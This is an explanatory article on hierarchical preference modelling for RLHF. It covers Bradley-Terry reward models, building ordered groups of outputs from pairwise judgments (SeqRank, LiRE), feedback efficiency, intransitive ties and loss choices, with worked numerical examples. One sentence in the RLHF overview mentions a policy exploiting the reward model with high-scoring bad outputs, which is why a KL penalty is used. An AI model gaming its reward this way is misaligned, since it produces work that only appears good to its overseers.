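# Hierarchical preference modelling for RLHF: ordered groups of outputs built on pairwise human feedback

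## What does a flat pairwise reward model learn, and what does a hierarchy add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Engineers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but most people can recognise it, such as a helpful answer, a fair summary or a simulated robot's backflip. In the usual version, an annotator picks the better of two outputs, and a model learns from many such picks to score any output. An output can be a language model's response to a prompt or a short segment of an agent's behaviour.

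Hierarchical preference modelling still asks people to compare pairs of outputs, but it also sorts outputs into ordered groups and requires the model to score everything in a higher group above everything in a lower one. The name covers a family of methods rather than a single standard algorithm. Some are for language models and others are for control tasks such as robotics, but all are meant to get more out of each human judgment.

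### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts from a model that already behaves reasonably well. For a language model, this usually means one that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts that preparation as a step and merges the next two steps into one. Keeping those two separate is helpful here because a hierarchy can be added at either step.

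1. Annotators compare outputs and answer "better", "worse" or, where the interface allows it, "equal". Each answer is one judgment. People find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to the judgments. This is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. For text, they usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in a small one that produces the score.
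3. They train the policy, which is the model that produces the outputs. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy under heavy training can find outputs that score well and are bad. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

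$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\tau$ controls the penalty for moving.

For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on their rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The reward models matched the choices of annotators outside their training group only 69.6% of the time, though the training annotators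 agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

### What one comparison teaches

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that suits the ranking of competitors by the results of their matches. Each item has a strength $p_i$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $e^{r_i}$ gives the form that RLHF uses:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

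The right-hand side is the logistic function, $\sigma$ for short, of the difference between the two scores.

The training loss for one judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. The loss is about 0.37 if the annotator prefers the first response and about 1.17 if the annotator prefers the second. A training step pushes the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second, and the push is stronger when the annotator prefers the lower-scored response.

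The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability of 0.69, so pairwise data cannot determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain the usual interpretation of the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model.) Under this interpretation, the size of the score gap between two responses reflects how much annotators would disagree about them. If the first response scores 0.8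 higher, roughly 69 annotators in 100 would prefer it.

A single judgment is not enough to determine that number. The loss on one pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it never reaches zero. The gap doesn't grow indefinitely because training also involves other pairs, the network has limits, and it is common, as Lambert mentions, to go through the data only once.

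Giving every output one number also makes the scores transitive: if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, regardless of how annotators would compare A and C. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this reliance on a single reward a strong structural restriction on preferences. Single scores also mean that a reward model ranks all outputs, even after training on scattered pairs. The scores are therefore ordered even without a hierarchy, which adds an order to the training data.

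### What isolated pairs leave out

A flat pairwise reward model learns from judged pairs, treating each as independent of the rest. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the norm in control tasks, where researchers repeatedly draw two segments of behaviour at random and ask for a judgment. Much of the vocabulary below comes from the paper's hierarchical alternative.

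Language model data can be just as sparse. Sun and colleagues describe the typical case as N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared with exactly one other. They contrast this with chatbot arenas, where people vote between answers from competing models. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons across 130 models, and each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average. Recovering N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than N/2.

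Suppose that, of six responses to one prompt, A is the best, B and C tie for second, and D, E and F tie for last. An annotator compares A with D, B with E, and C with F, and prefers the first response in each pair. Even without ties, there are 720 possible orders of the six responses, and 90 of them fit all three preferences, including some that put A fifth, so the data don't show whether A is better than B.

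The resulting scores are usually better than this suggests, because the reward model computes each score from features of the text instead of estimating six free numbers. A judgment about one pair therefore also changes the scores of similar responses. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting the model amounts to ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Sun and colleagues bound the error of a neural network version and show that the error in its predicted probabilities shrinks to zero as the number of pairs grows, provided the true reward is smooth enough and training comes close to the optimum.

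A reward model trained on independently sampled pairs can learn something about relative strength from resemblances between outputs. Choi and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that it cannot, on the grounds that no segment is compared with several others. The model still lacks direct evidence about how any particular output compares with many others. The argument for a hierarchy is best understood as a claim that it takes fewer judgments to reach a given quality.

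Annotators could also grade the strength of a preference, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Choi and colleagues object that finer grades cost more to collect. Lambert adds that most developers who collect them discard the grades and keep only which response won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference, $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$. With a margin of 3 (Lambert's example is a response graded 5 against one graded 2), the loss stays above 0.69 until the scores differ by more than 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

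Whether strength matters depends on how one uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order. That is enough when a system generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one, but policy training with the drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescales. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by about 2.2, and a gap of 3 multiplies it by about 20.

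RLHF has never been entirely flat in this sense. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists early projects that collected rankings of several responses, or both scores and rankings, alongside projects that offered a choice of two. Ouyang and colleagues asked each annotator to rank between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled those pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one training item prevented this. One can also fit a whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a choice of the best item, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the model reduces to Bradley-Terry when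 there are only two items.

### Ordered groups

A full ranking places one output above the other in every pair, even when an annotator cannot tell them apart. Ordered groups allow ties, because each group is a set of outputs that count as equally good, ranked above or below the other groups. Choi and colleagues write the groups from worst to best as $g_1 \prec g_2 \prec \dots \prec g_s$. The six responses make three groups, with A above {B, C} above {D, E, F}.

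The group-level constraint is the requirement that every output in a higher group score above every output in a lower group. Put differently, the lowest score in the higher group must exceed the highest score in the lower one:

$$\min_{y \in g_m} r(y) \;>\; \max_{y \in g_n} r(y) \quad \text{whenever } m > n$$

Suppose a reward model scores A at 2.1, B at 1.2, C at 0.9, D at 0.4, E at 1.0 and F at −0.3. It gets all three isolated comparisons right, since A outscores D, B outscores E, and C outscores F. But it breaks the group-level constraint, because E is in the bottom group and outscores C. The flat loss has no term comparing C with E, so training doesn't directly correct this mistake.

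The order of the groups supplies the missing term through a derived pair, a labelled pair that follows from the order although no annotator compared the two outputs directly. This inference assumes that people's judgments are transitive, whereas the transitivity used earlier was a fact about numbers. Choi and colleagues assume that any two outputs receive exactly one of the three answers and that both "better" and "equal" are transitive.

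The mixed case follows from those assumptions. Suppose A is better than B, and B is equal to C. If C were better than A, it would also be better than B, which contradicts the tie. If C were equal to A, then A would be equal to B, which contradicts the first judgment. So A is better than C. Choi and colleagues concede that real annotators' judgments may not always be transitive.

Five judgments can be enough to order all six responses: A over B, B equal to C, C over D, D equal to E, and E equal to F. Six responses make 15 pairs, so the other 10 are derived from these five. Of the 15 pairs, 11 place one response above another and 4 are ties. The feedback efficiency, which is the number of labelled pairs per judgment with derived pairs included, is therefore 3, compared with 1 for isolated pairs. Five is the minimum because fewer comparisons cannot link six responses. Practical procedures for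 building the groups usually need more because nobody knows in advance which five to ask for.

That ratio somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The ten derived pairs contain no human opinion beyond the five judgments behind them. If the annotator mistakenly prefers D to C, all six labels between the middle and bottom groups are reversed, and the position of A relative to D, E and F becomes unknown. Five judgments on separate pairs would also have covered ten different responses instead of six.

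The order carries some information about strength, which Choi and colleagues call second-order preference. B lies between A and D, so the gap from A to D must be larger than the gap from A to B or from B to D. But the order doesn't determine which of those two smaller gaps is larger, or whether A is far better than B or barely better.

### Other meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers on preference learning also use the word for at least three other arrangements:

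- Ranked criteria, where one standard takes precedence over another. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes a "hierarchical re-ranking" that places correct answers above incorrect ones and only then favours shorter answers.
- Levels within a long task, where some preferences concern the overall plan or its subgoals and others concern the individual steps.
- Groups of annotators. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, fit one reward to the pairwise judgments of a target population and another to those of a protected group, then maximise the first reward, with a penalty for drift, while holding the second above a minimum. That minimum applies to an average over prompts and responses, whereas a group-level constraint covers every pair of outputs across two groups. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, use "hierarchical" for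 merging annotators' opinions within each criterion and then across criteria.

From here on, "groups" means groups of outputs, and one later section takes up ranked criteria and task levels.

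## How are ordered groups built from pairwise answers?

Five judgments were enough to order the six responses in the earlier example, but picking the right five required already knowing the order. In practice, a program has to choose each comparison using only the answers collected so far. Each time it draws a new output, it needs a rule for which earlier output to show beside it. That rule determines how many other pairs can be ordered from the annotator's answer without asking about them.

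### Comparing each output with one earlier output

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes two such rules, together called SeqRank, for control tasks, where the outputs are segments of behaviour. The annotator makes one judgment per new output, so N judgments cover N + 1 outputs.

In sequential comparison, the annotator compares each new output with the one just before it. Derived pairs come only from runs of answers that go in the same direction. If the third output beats the second and the fourth beats the third, then the fourth also beats the second. But if the third beats the second and the fourth loses to the third, these two answers don't determine which of the second and fourth is better.

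In root comparison, the annotator compares each new output with the best one so far. If the new output wins, it becomes the best, and by transitivity it ranks above all earlier outputs. If it loses, the only new ranked pair is the one the annotator judged.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate both rules with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both rules use nine judgments. Sequential comparison produces two long runs, 8-6-4-3 and 3-7-9-10, which yield six ordered pairs each. The other three judgments yield one pair each, for a total of 15. In root comparison, the segments with rewards 5, 8, 9 and 10 each become the best so far when they arrive, and they yield 1, 3, 8 and 9 pairs. The five segments that lose their comparisons add one pair each, for a total of 26. A complete order of ten segments would yield 45 pairs.

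That arrival order happens to be a lucky one, so the useful figure is an average over all possible orders. For root comparison it is easy to derive. The $k$-th output is the best so far with probability $1/k$, in which case it gains $k-1$ pairs, and otherwise it gains one. On average it therefore adds $2 - 2/k$ pairs, and $M$ outputs give

$$\sum_{k=2}^{M}\left(2-\frac{2}{k}\right) = 2\left(M-\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

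labelled pairs from $M-1$ judgments. The feedback efficiency approaches 2 as $M$ grows, but it gets there slowly. With ten outputs, the average is 14 pairs, or about 1.6 per judgment.

For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues give a limit of $1/(e-2)$, or about 1.39 pairs per judgment. The exact limit appears to be slightly higher, at $2(e-2)$, or about 1.44. Two outputs that arrived $j$ places apart form a labelled pair only if the whole stretch between them rises or falls steadily, which happens with probability $2/(j+1)!$, and these probabilities sum to $2(e-2)$. For four outputs, which can be checked by hand, the 24 possible orders average 3.75 pairs, while the paper's recurrence gives 3.72, a difference of no practical importance.

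The best and worst cases differ much more than the averages do. If outputs arrive from worst to best, both rules recover the complete order and yield $(N+1)/2$ pairs per judgment. In the worst case, neither rule yields any derived pairs.

SeqRank usually produces a partial order rather than ordered groups in the full sense. Hwang and colleagues assume that the annotator always prefers one of the two segments, so there are no ties. In the example, the segments worth 6, 4, 3 and 7 all lost to the one worth 8. Nobody has compared those four with one another, so treating them as a group of equals would be a mistake.

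### Inserting each output into a ranked list

LiRE, short for Listwise Reward Estimation, is the method of Choi and colleagues, and it does build ordered groups. The program keeps a list of groups from worst to best and places each new output as follows:

1. The annotator compares the new output with a member of the middle group. If the number of groups is even, the program uses the lower of the two middle groups.
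2. If the answer is "equal", the output joins that group and the search ends.
3. If the answer is "better", the search continues in the same way among the groups above. If it is "worse", it continues among the groups below.
4. If no groups remain to search, the output forms a new group at that point in the list.

Programmers know this procedure as binary insertion sort, with a person answering the comparisons. If the six responses from the earlier example, with A above {B, C} above {D, E, F}, arrive in the order B, D, A, C, E, F, the procedure runs like this:

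| New output | Annotator's answers | List afterwards, worst to best | Judgments so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | none needed | {B} | 0 |
| D | worse than B | {D}, {B} | 1 |
| A | better than D, better than B | {D}, {B}, {A} | 3 |
| C | equal to B | {D}, {B, C}, {A} | 4 |
| E | worse than B, equal to D | {D, E}, {B, C}, {A} | 6 |
| F | worse than B, equal to D | {D, E, F}, {B, C}, {A} | 8 |

The finished list labels all 15 pairs. The annotator judged 8 of them and the other 7 are derived, so the feedback efficiency is about 1.9. The number of judgments depends on the order in which the responses arrive. If they arrived alphabetically, 7 judgments would be enough.

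SeqRank's rules each need only 5 judgments for the same six responses in the same order, but they leave much of the ranking unknown. If we let the annotator answer "equal" here too, sequential comparison yields 8 labelled pairs, and the only one that includes B shows that B beats D. Root comparison yields 6 pairs. It identifies A as the best but leaves C and F unranked relative to each other, because A came third and each later response was compared only with A and lost.

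LiRE's advantage grows with the length of the list. Placing an output in a list of $m$ groups takes at most $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil$ judgments, so the number of judgments per placement grows more slowly than the number of pairs each placement adds. Placing $M$ outputs takes on the order of $M \log M$ judgments and yields $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the feedback efficiency is of order $M/\log M$. With 100 outputs and no ties, LiRE needs at most 573 judgments for 4,950 pairs, or at least 8.6 pairs per judgment. With 1,000 outputs, it needs at most 8,977 judgments and yields at least 55 pairs per judgment.

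Ties further reduce the number of judgments needed. An annotator who can distinguish only seven levels of quality never creates more than seven groups, so placing an output never takes more than three judgments, however many outputs there are. The drawback is that more of the resulting pairs are ties.

Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, tested a similar idea with human annotators, but on medical images and without training a reward model. Two technicians ranked 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them, answering "left", "right" or "no difference". A different sorting algorithm chose the pairs. The technicians needed 206 and 211 comparisons, while judging every pair would have taken 1,225. One technician needed 105 comparisons instead of 435 for 30 images, and 310 instead of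 2,415 for 70 images. The number of pairs per judgment therefore rose from about 4 with 30 images to 6 with 50 and 8 with 70.

The saving in time was smaller than the saving in judgments. The more experienced technician took 3.2 seconds per comparison when sorting and 1.2 seconds when judging every pair, so total time fell from 25 minutes to just under 11. Jang and colleagues suggest that people hurry when they face more than a thousand comparisons. Sorting probably also produces harder questions, because the search for an output's place ends with comparisons to its nearest neighbours, while randomly drawn pairs include many easy ones. If the same applies to LiRE, counting judgments somewhat overstates its efficiency.

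### The price: fewer distinct outputs

Placing an output precisely uses judgments that could have covered new outputs. Choi and colleagues measure this by the number of distinct outputs per judgment, which they call sample diversity.

| Procedure | Labelled pairs per judgment | Distinct outputs per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 1 | 2 |
| SeqRank, sequential comparison | about 1.4 on average | about 1 |
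| SeqRank, root comparison | about 2 on average | about 1 |
| LiRE, one list of $M$ outputs | order $M/\log M$ | order $1/\log M$ |

This matters because a reward model has to score outputs it has never seen, and a narrow sample may leave out whole types of behaviour. Choi and colleagues therefore build several shorter lists. They cap the number of judgments per list, at 100 by default, and start a new list when they reach the cap. The first few placements in any list take the fewest judgments, so restarting often lets the same number of judgments cover more outputs.

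Suppose the budget is 500 judgments, no two outputs are equal and every search takes its maximum length. Independent pairs would cover 1,000 outputs and give 500 labelled pairs. One long list would cover only 89 outputs but give 3,916 pairs. Five lists of 100 judgments each would cover 130 outputs and give 1,625 pairs. Splitting the list loses the pairs between lists, because no judgment compares groups in different lists. Capping each list at one judgment is the same as judging independent pairs.

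Real lists hold more outputs than this calculation suggests, because ties shorten the searches. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with the cap at 100, a list held about 47 outputs in roughly nine groups, and feedback efficiency averaged 11.3, compared with 2.2 for sequential comparison (SeqRank). The 2.2 is above SeqRank's theoretical average because the simulation figures count ties as labelled pairs. Longer lists mostly led to better policies in their tests, despite the loss of diversity.

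These figures depend on being able to compare every output with every other. In a control task, all the segments can be attempts at the same task, so a list can grow to dozens of outputs. A language model's responses can usually be compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so each prompt needs its own list. With nine responses and no ties, LiRE needs up to 21 judgments for 36 pairs, or about 1.7 pairs per judgment. The large gains implied by the $M/\log M$ formula therefore don't carry over to a typical language model dataset, which has many prompts and few responses to each.

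Choi and colleagues acknowledge that LiRE cannot collect the judgments for one list in parallel, because each question depends on the previous answer and must wait for it. Root comparison has the same problem, but sequential comparison avoids it because the program can fix the pairs in advance and divide them among many annotators. A team using LiRE could still build separate lists at the same time. Jang and colleagues dealt with the related problem of annotators taking breaks by storing every answer. Their program reruns the sort from the beginning, looks up the answers it already has, and stops at the first comparison that nobody has made.

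### Asking for several outputs at once

Annotators can instead rank several outputs shown together, a method Ouyang and colleagues used to speed up collection. If a ranking of nine responses counts as one judgment, its feedback efficiency is 36, much higher than LiRE's.

That comparison is unfair, because the annotator still has to work out the ranking, without a program to organise the comparisons. No procedure can guarantee to sort nine distinct items in fewer than 19 better-or-worse decisions, so even a perfectly efficient annotator would get about 1.9 pairs from each mental comparison, close to what LiRE achieves on a list of that size. A ranking may still save time, because the annotator reads each response once and can keep all of them in view.

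The saving depends on what people are judging. Annotators can reread texts as they rank them, but they have to remember video clips. Hwang and colleagues object to full rankings for this reason and argue that an annotator should only have to compare two segments at a time. Participants in their study also said it was convenient to compare new segments with their current favourite.

Other formats don't require a full ranking. In best-worst scaling, the annotator sees a small set of items and picks only the best and the worst. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) describes a dataset in which annotators saw four sentence pairs at a time and picked the most and least closely related. It explains that these two choices settle five of the six comparisons among the four items, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Those two resemble a tied group, but the annotator never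 judged them equal.

Annotators can also sort outputs into groups by grading each one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) combines grades with sequential comparison. A person watches a robot's movements one at a time, compares each with the one before, and also labels it with a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". These categories are ordered groups, and assigning them takes one answer per output. But grades are less consistent between people. When Jang and colleagues' two technicians graded the same 50 scans as having no, mild, moderate or severe blurring, they needed only 50 answers each, but their results agreed less closely than when they compared pairs. Two raters and one type of image are limited evidence, but it is a familiar problem that people can agree on which of two scans is worse without agreeing on where "moderate" begins.

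Software can do part of the sorting. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups similar behaviours on screen so that a person can compare whole groups. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the annotator with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model ranks three to five images by how far a task has progressed, so one query yields 3 to 10 pairs. The burden on memory matters less for a model, but the labels no longer come from people.

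### Why "equal" is a delicate answer

LiRE relies on the answer "equal" to form its groups and treats it as transitive, though people's judgments of equality often aren't. Two cups of coffee that differ by a grain of sugar taste the same, but in a long row of cups, each with one more grain than the last, the first can taste bitter and the last sweet.

Choi and colleagues' own simulated annotator can violate the transitivity that LiRE assumes. It judges segments of 25 steps, with each step worth between 0 and 10 points, and answers "equal" whenever two totals differ by less than 12.5. If segments X, Y and Z have totals of 120, 110 and 100, it calls X equal to Y and Y equal to Z, but prefers X to Z. This happens without any noise or carelessness in the answers.

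The groups then depend on accidents of the procedure:

- X and Y arrive first and form a group. If the annotator compares Z with Y, all three end up together, and the list labels X and Z as equal despite a visible difference.
- If the annotator instead compares Z with X, then Z goes into a lower group. The list labels Y as better than Z, although the annotator would have called them equal.
- If X and Z arrive first, they form separate groups. Y is then compared with Z, the lower of the two, and joins it. Now the list labels X as better than Y.

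The pseudocode for LiRE has the annotator compare the new output with a member of the group but doesn't specify which one. If it is always the newest member, eleven segments with totals falling from 120 to 20 in steps of 10 could all end up in one group. If it is always the first member, every member's total is within 12.5 points of the first member's, so any two members differ by less than 25. Neighbouring groups can still overlap. With first members at 100 and 113, a segment worth 110 could join the lower group and one worth 101 the upper group, which reverses their order. But any pair reversed in this way differs by less than 12.5 points, too little for this annotator to notice. A real annotator's threshold would vary between comparisons, so these guarantees would be weaker.

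Part of the problem is that "equal" can mean either that two outputs are of equal quality or that the judge cannot decide between them. The prompt for judge models in *ELSPR* (2025) asks for the same tie answer in both cases. Equal quality is transitive, but a judge who cannot decide between A and B, or between B and C, may still prefer A to C. If an interface offers only one button for both cases, LiRE will treat every tie as a judgement of equal quality.

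Ties also make more contradictions possible. Four items form four different sets of three. Without ties, at most two of those sets can be inconsistent, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that with ties all four can be.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often this happens when language models act as judges. They counted a set of responses as inconsistent if any three of them violated transitivity, including cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four responses and 24.3% of sets of five were inconsistent. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 32.4% and 54.7%. Most of the violations involved ties. These rates don't transfer directly to people, partly because each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Wang and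 colleagues recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Many of the ties therefore reflect sensitivity to position rather than a perception of equal quality.

To fix this, they added up the judge's probabilities for "win", "tie" and "lose" over both orders and took the most probable answer, which cut GPT-4o's rate for sets of four to 2.8%. Human annotators don't report probabilities, so the nearest equivalent is to ask again or ask several people. Both use up judgments that the list was supposed to save. Another option, implied by SeqRank's assumptions, is to remove the "equal" button. Annotators then have to guess on close calls, and a binary search gives a guess the same weight as any other answer.

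## How is a reward model trained on ordered groups?

Training a standard reward model on ordered groups requires changing only the loss. The possible losses differ mainly in how they handle ties and how strong their assumptions are about the distance between groups.

### Turning the groups back into pairs

The simplest approach is to list every pair in the finished order and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each one, as Choi and colleagues do in LiRE. Each pair gets a label $q$, which is 1 if the first output is in the higher group, 0 if it is in the lower group, and 0.5 if both are in the same group. If $d$ is the first output's score minus the second's, the loss is

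$$\ell(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With $q = 1$ this is the ordinary flat loss. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions by browsing the web, labelled ties 0.5 before LiRE did. Its annotators gave preferences from −1 to 1, but the reward model's training data kept only the sign of each preference, with every zero labelled 0.5.

For a tie, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is negative when $d$ is below zero and positive when $d$ is above zero, so the loss is smallest at $d = 0$, where the two scores are equal. The loss is 0.69 at $d = 0$, 0.77 at $d = 0.8$ and 1.55 at $d = 3$. The minimum isn't zero, but this doesn't affect training, which depends only on the slope.

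In the earlier example, the reward model scored C at 0.9 and E at 1.0, which is the wrong order. The derived pair "C over E" adds a loss of 0.74. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model assigned to the wrong order, which is 0.52 here. For A over F, where the gap is already 2.4, the gradient is only 0.08. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or only just correctly, and many derived pairs between distant groups soon have little effect.

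A trained model can still violate the group-level constraint, because the loss only penalises violations. Once the scores fit the order, doubling them all lowers the loss on every ranked pair and leaves it unchanged for exactly equal ties, so the loss can always be reduced further. With repeated human judgments, disagreement between annotators prevents this. Derived pairs contain no disagreement because they come from a single consistent order. The size of a gap between scores therefore depends on how long training runs and what limits the network has, and shouldn't be read as a measure of how many people would agree. Choi and colleagues set such a limit with the tanh function, which levels off at a fixed maximum and minimum.

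The sizes of the groups also affect the gaps between their scores. Suppose scores must lie between 0 and 4 and the model can otherwise set all six freely. The loss on all 15 pairs is then smallest when A is at 4, B and C are at about 2.6, and D, E and F are at 0. The middle group ends up closer to A because six pairs push it away from the bottom group and only two push it away from A, even though no annotator said that B was closer to A than to D.

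LiRE also changes the formula for the predicted probability to $r_i/(r_i + r_j)$, with positive scores, so the score is the Bradley-Terry strength itself instead of its logarithm. If three segments have strengths 1, 2 and 4, each beats the one below it with probability 2/3. Their scores are evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic scale, while in LiRE the top gap is twice the lower one. Both scales give the same predictions, but LiRE gives the policy a larger reward for moving from good behaviour to the best.

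### Every member or the average?

Requiring the higher group to have the higher average score is much weaker than requiring each of its outputs to outscore every output in the lower group, though it replaces 400 comparisons with one when each group has 20 outputs. Suppose the outputs in the higher group score 3 and 0, and both outputs in the lower group score 1. The higher group has the higher average, 1.5 against 1, but one of its outputs scores below both outputs in the lower group.

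The two versions also train the model differently. The Bradley-Terry loss on the averages is 0.47, and training can reduce it by raising the score of 3 to 5 and leaving the score of 0 unchanged. A loss on the four member pairs acts mostly on the output that is out of place, because each pair containing the 0 contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.73, while each pair containing the 3 contributes 0.12.

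There are cheaper ways to keep the constraint on every member:

- Compare only the lowest-scoring output in the higher group with the highest-scoring output in the lower group. The risk is that an output placed in the wrong group by mistake is likely to be one of those two, and it would then dominate training. An average is more forgiving of such mistakes.
- Compare only neighbouring groups. Because scores are transitive, the order of more distant groups follows. This removes three of the 11 ranked pairs in the example. Those three are redundant as constraints, though including them does push the top and bottom groups further apart.

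### Scoring a whole ranking at once

The Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to a complete ranking instead of to separate pairs. For outputs ranked from best to worst as $y_1, \dots, y_K$, it is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Each factor is the chance of choosing the next output from those that remain.

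In an example with three outputs, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the outputs are ranked in that order. The chance of choosing the first from all three is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or about 0.67. The chance of choosing the second from the remaining two is $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and the last choice is certain. The probability of the whole ranking is therefore about 0.49, and the loss is 0.72.

Splitting the same ranking into three pairs gives nearly the same result. The three Bradley-Terry probabilities multiply to 0.47, and their losses add up to 0.75. But the pairwise version treats the comparisons as independent, so it gives about 13% of the probability to circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Plackett-Luce divides all the probability among the six possible rankings. Zhu and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, both versions converge to the true reward,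 and the full-ranking version is more precise with enough data.

Ties are a problem because Plackett-Luce only covers strict rankings. A program could put the members of each group in a random order. If it draws a new order each time, the opposing updates balance out and the tied scores move toward each other. If it keeps one order throughout, the model learns preferences that nobody expressed.

Another option is to add up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit the groups. For A above {B, C} above {D, E, F}, 12 rankings fit. This treats the order within a group as unknown rather than treating its members as equal. If all six responses were in one group, the sum would be 1 whatever their scores, and the model would learn nothing. The same approach suits SeqRank's partial orders. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as groups grow, since a single group of ten has more than 3.6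 million internal orders.

Choi and colleagues' listwise version of LiRE avoids this by giving every member of a group the same target score. With $k$ groups, the $m$-th group from the top gets a target of $(k+1-m)R/k$, where $R$ is the highest score the model can give. For three groups and $R = 3$, the targets are 3, 2 and 1. The method then computes the probability that each output would come first if these were the true scores. If an output's strength is the exponential of its score, the probabilities are about 0.47 for A, 0.17 each for B and C, and 0.06 each for D, E and F. Training moves the model's first-place probabilities towards these values, using ten segments from the list at each step.

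This handles ties well, but it spaces the groups evenly regardless of how much they differ. In LiRE's tests, the pairwise loss did better on most tasks.

### Fixed margins between groups

With plain derived pairs, "A over B" and "A over D" have the same label, although the second pair is two groups apart. One way to ask for a wider separation is to subtract a margin that grows with the distance. For an output $y_i$ in group $m$ and an output $y_j$ in a lower group $n$, the loss becomes

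$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j) - c\,(m-n)\big)$$

With $c = 1$, the loss stays above 0.69 until A leads B by 1 and D by 2.

Developers have used similar adjustments for pairs that annotators graded by strength. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three of them:

| Adjustment | Values, strongest grade first | Effect on the score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (Llama 2) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Keeps pushing hard until the gap exceeds the margin |
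| Scaled loss (HelpSteer2) | 3, 2, 1 | Pushes harder for stronger grades, with no target gap |
| Soft label (Apple's 2024 models) | for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | Aims for gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 |

By the formula for derived pairs, the loss for a soft label of $q$ is smallest at a target gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Ties have a label of 0.5, so their target gap is zero.

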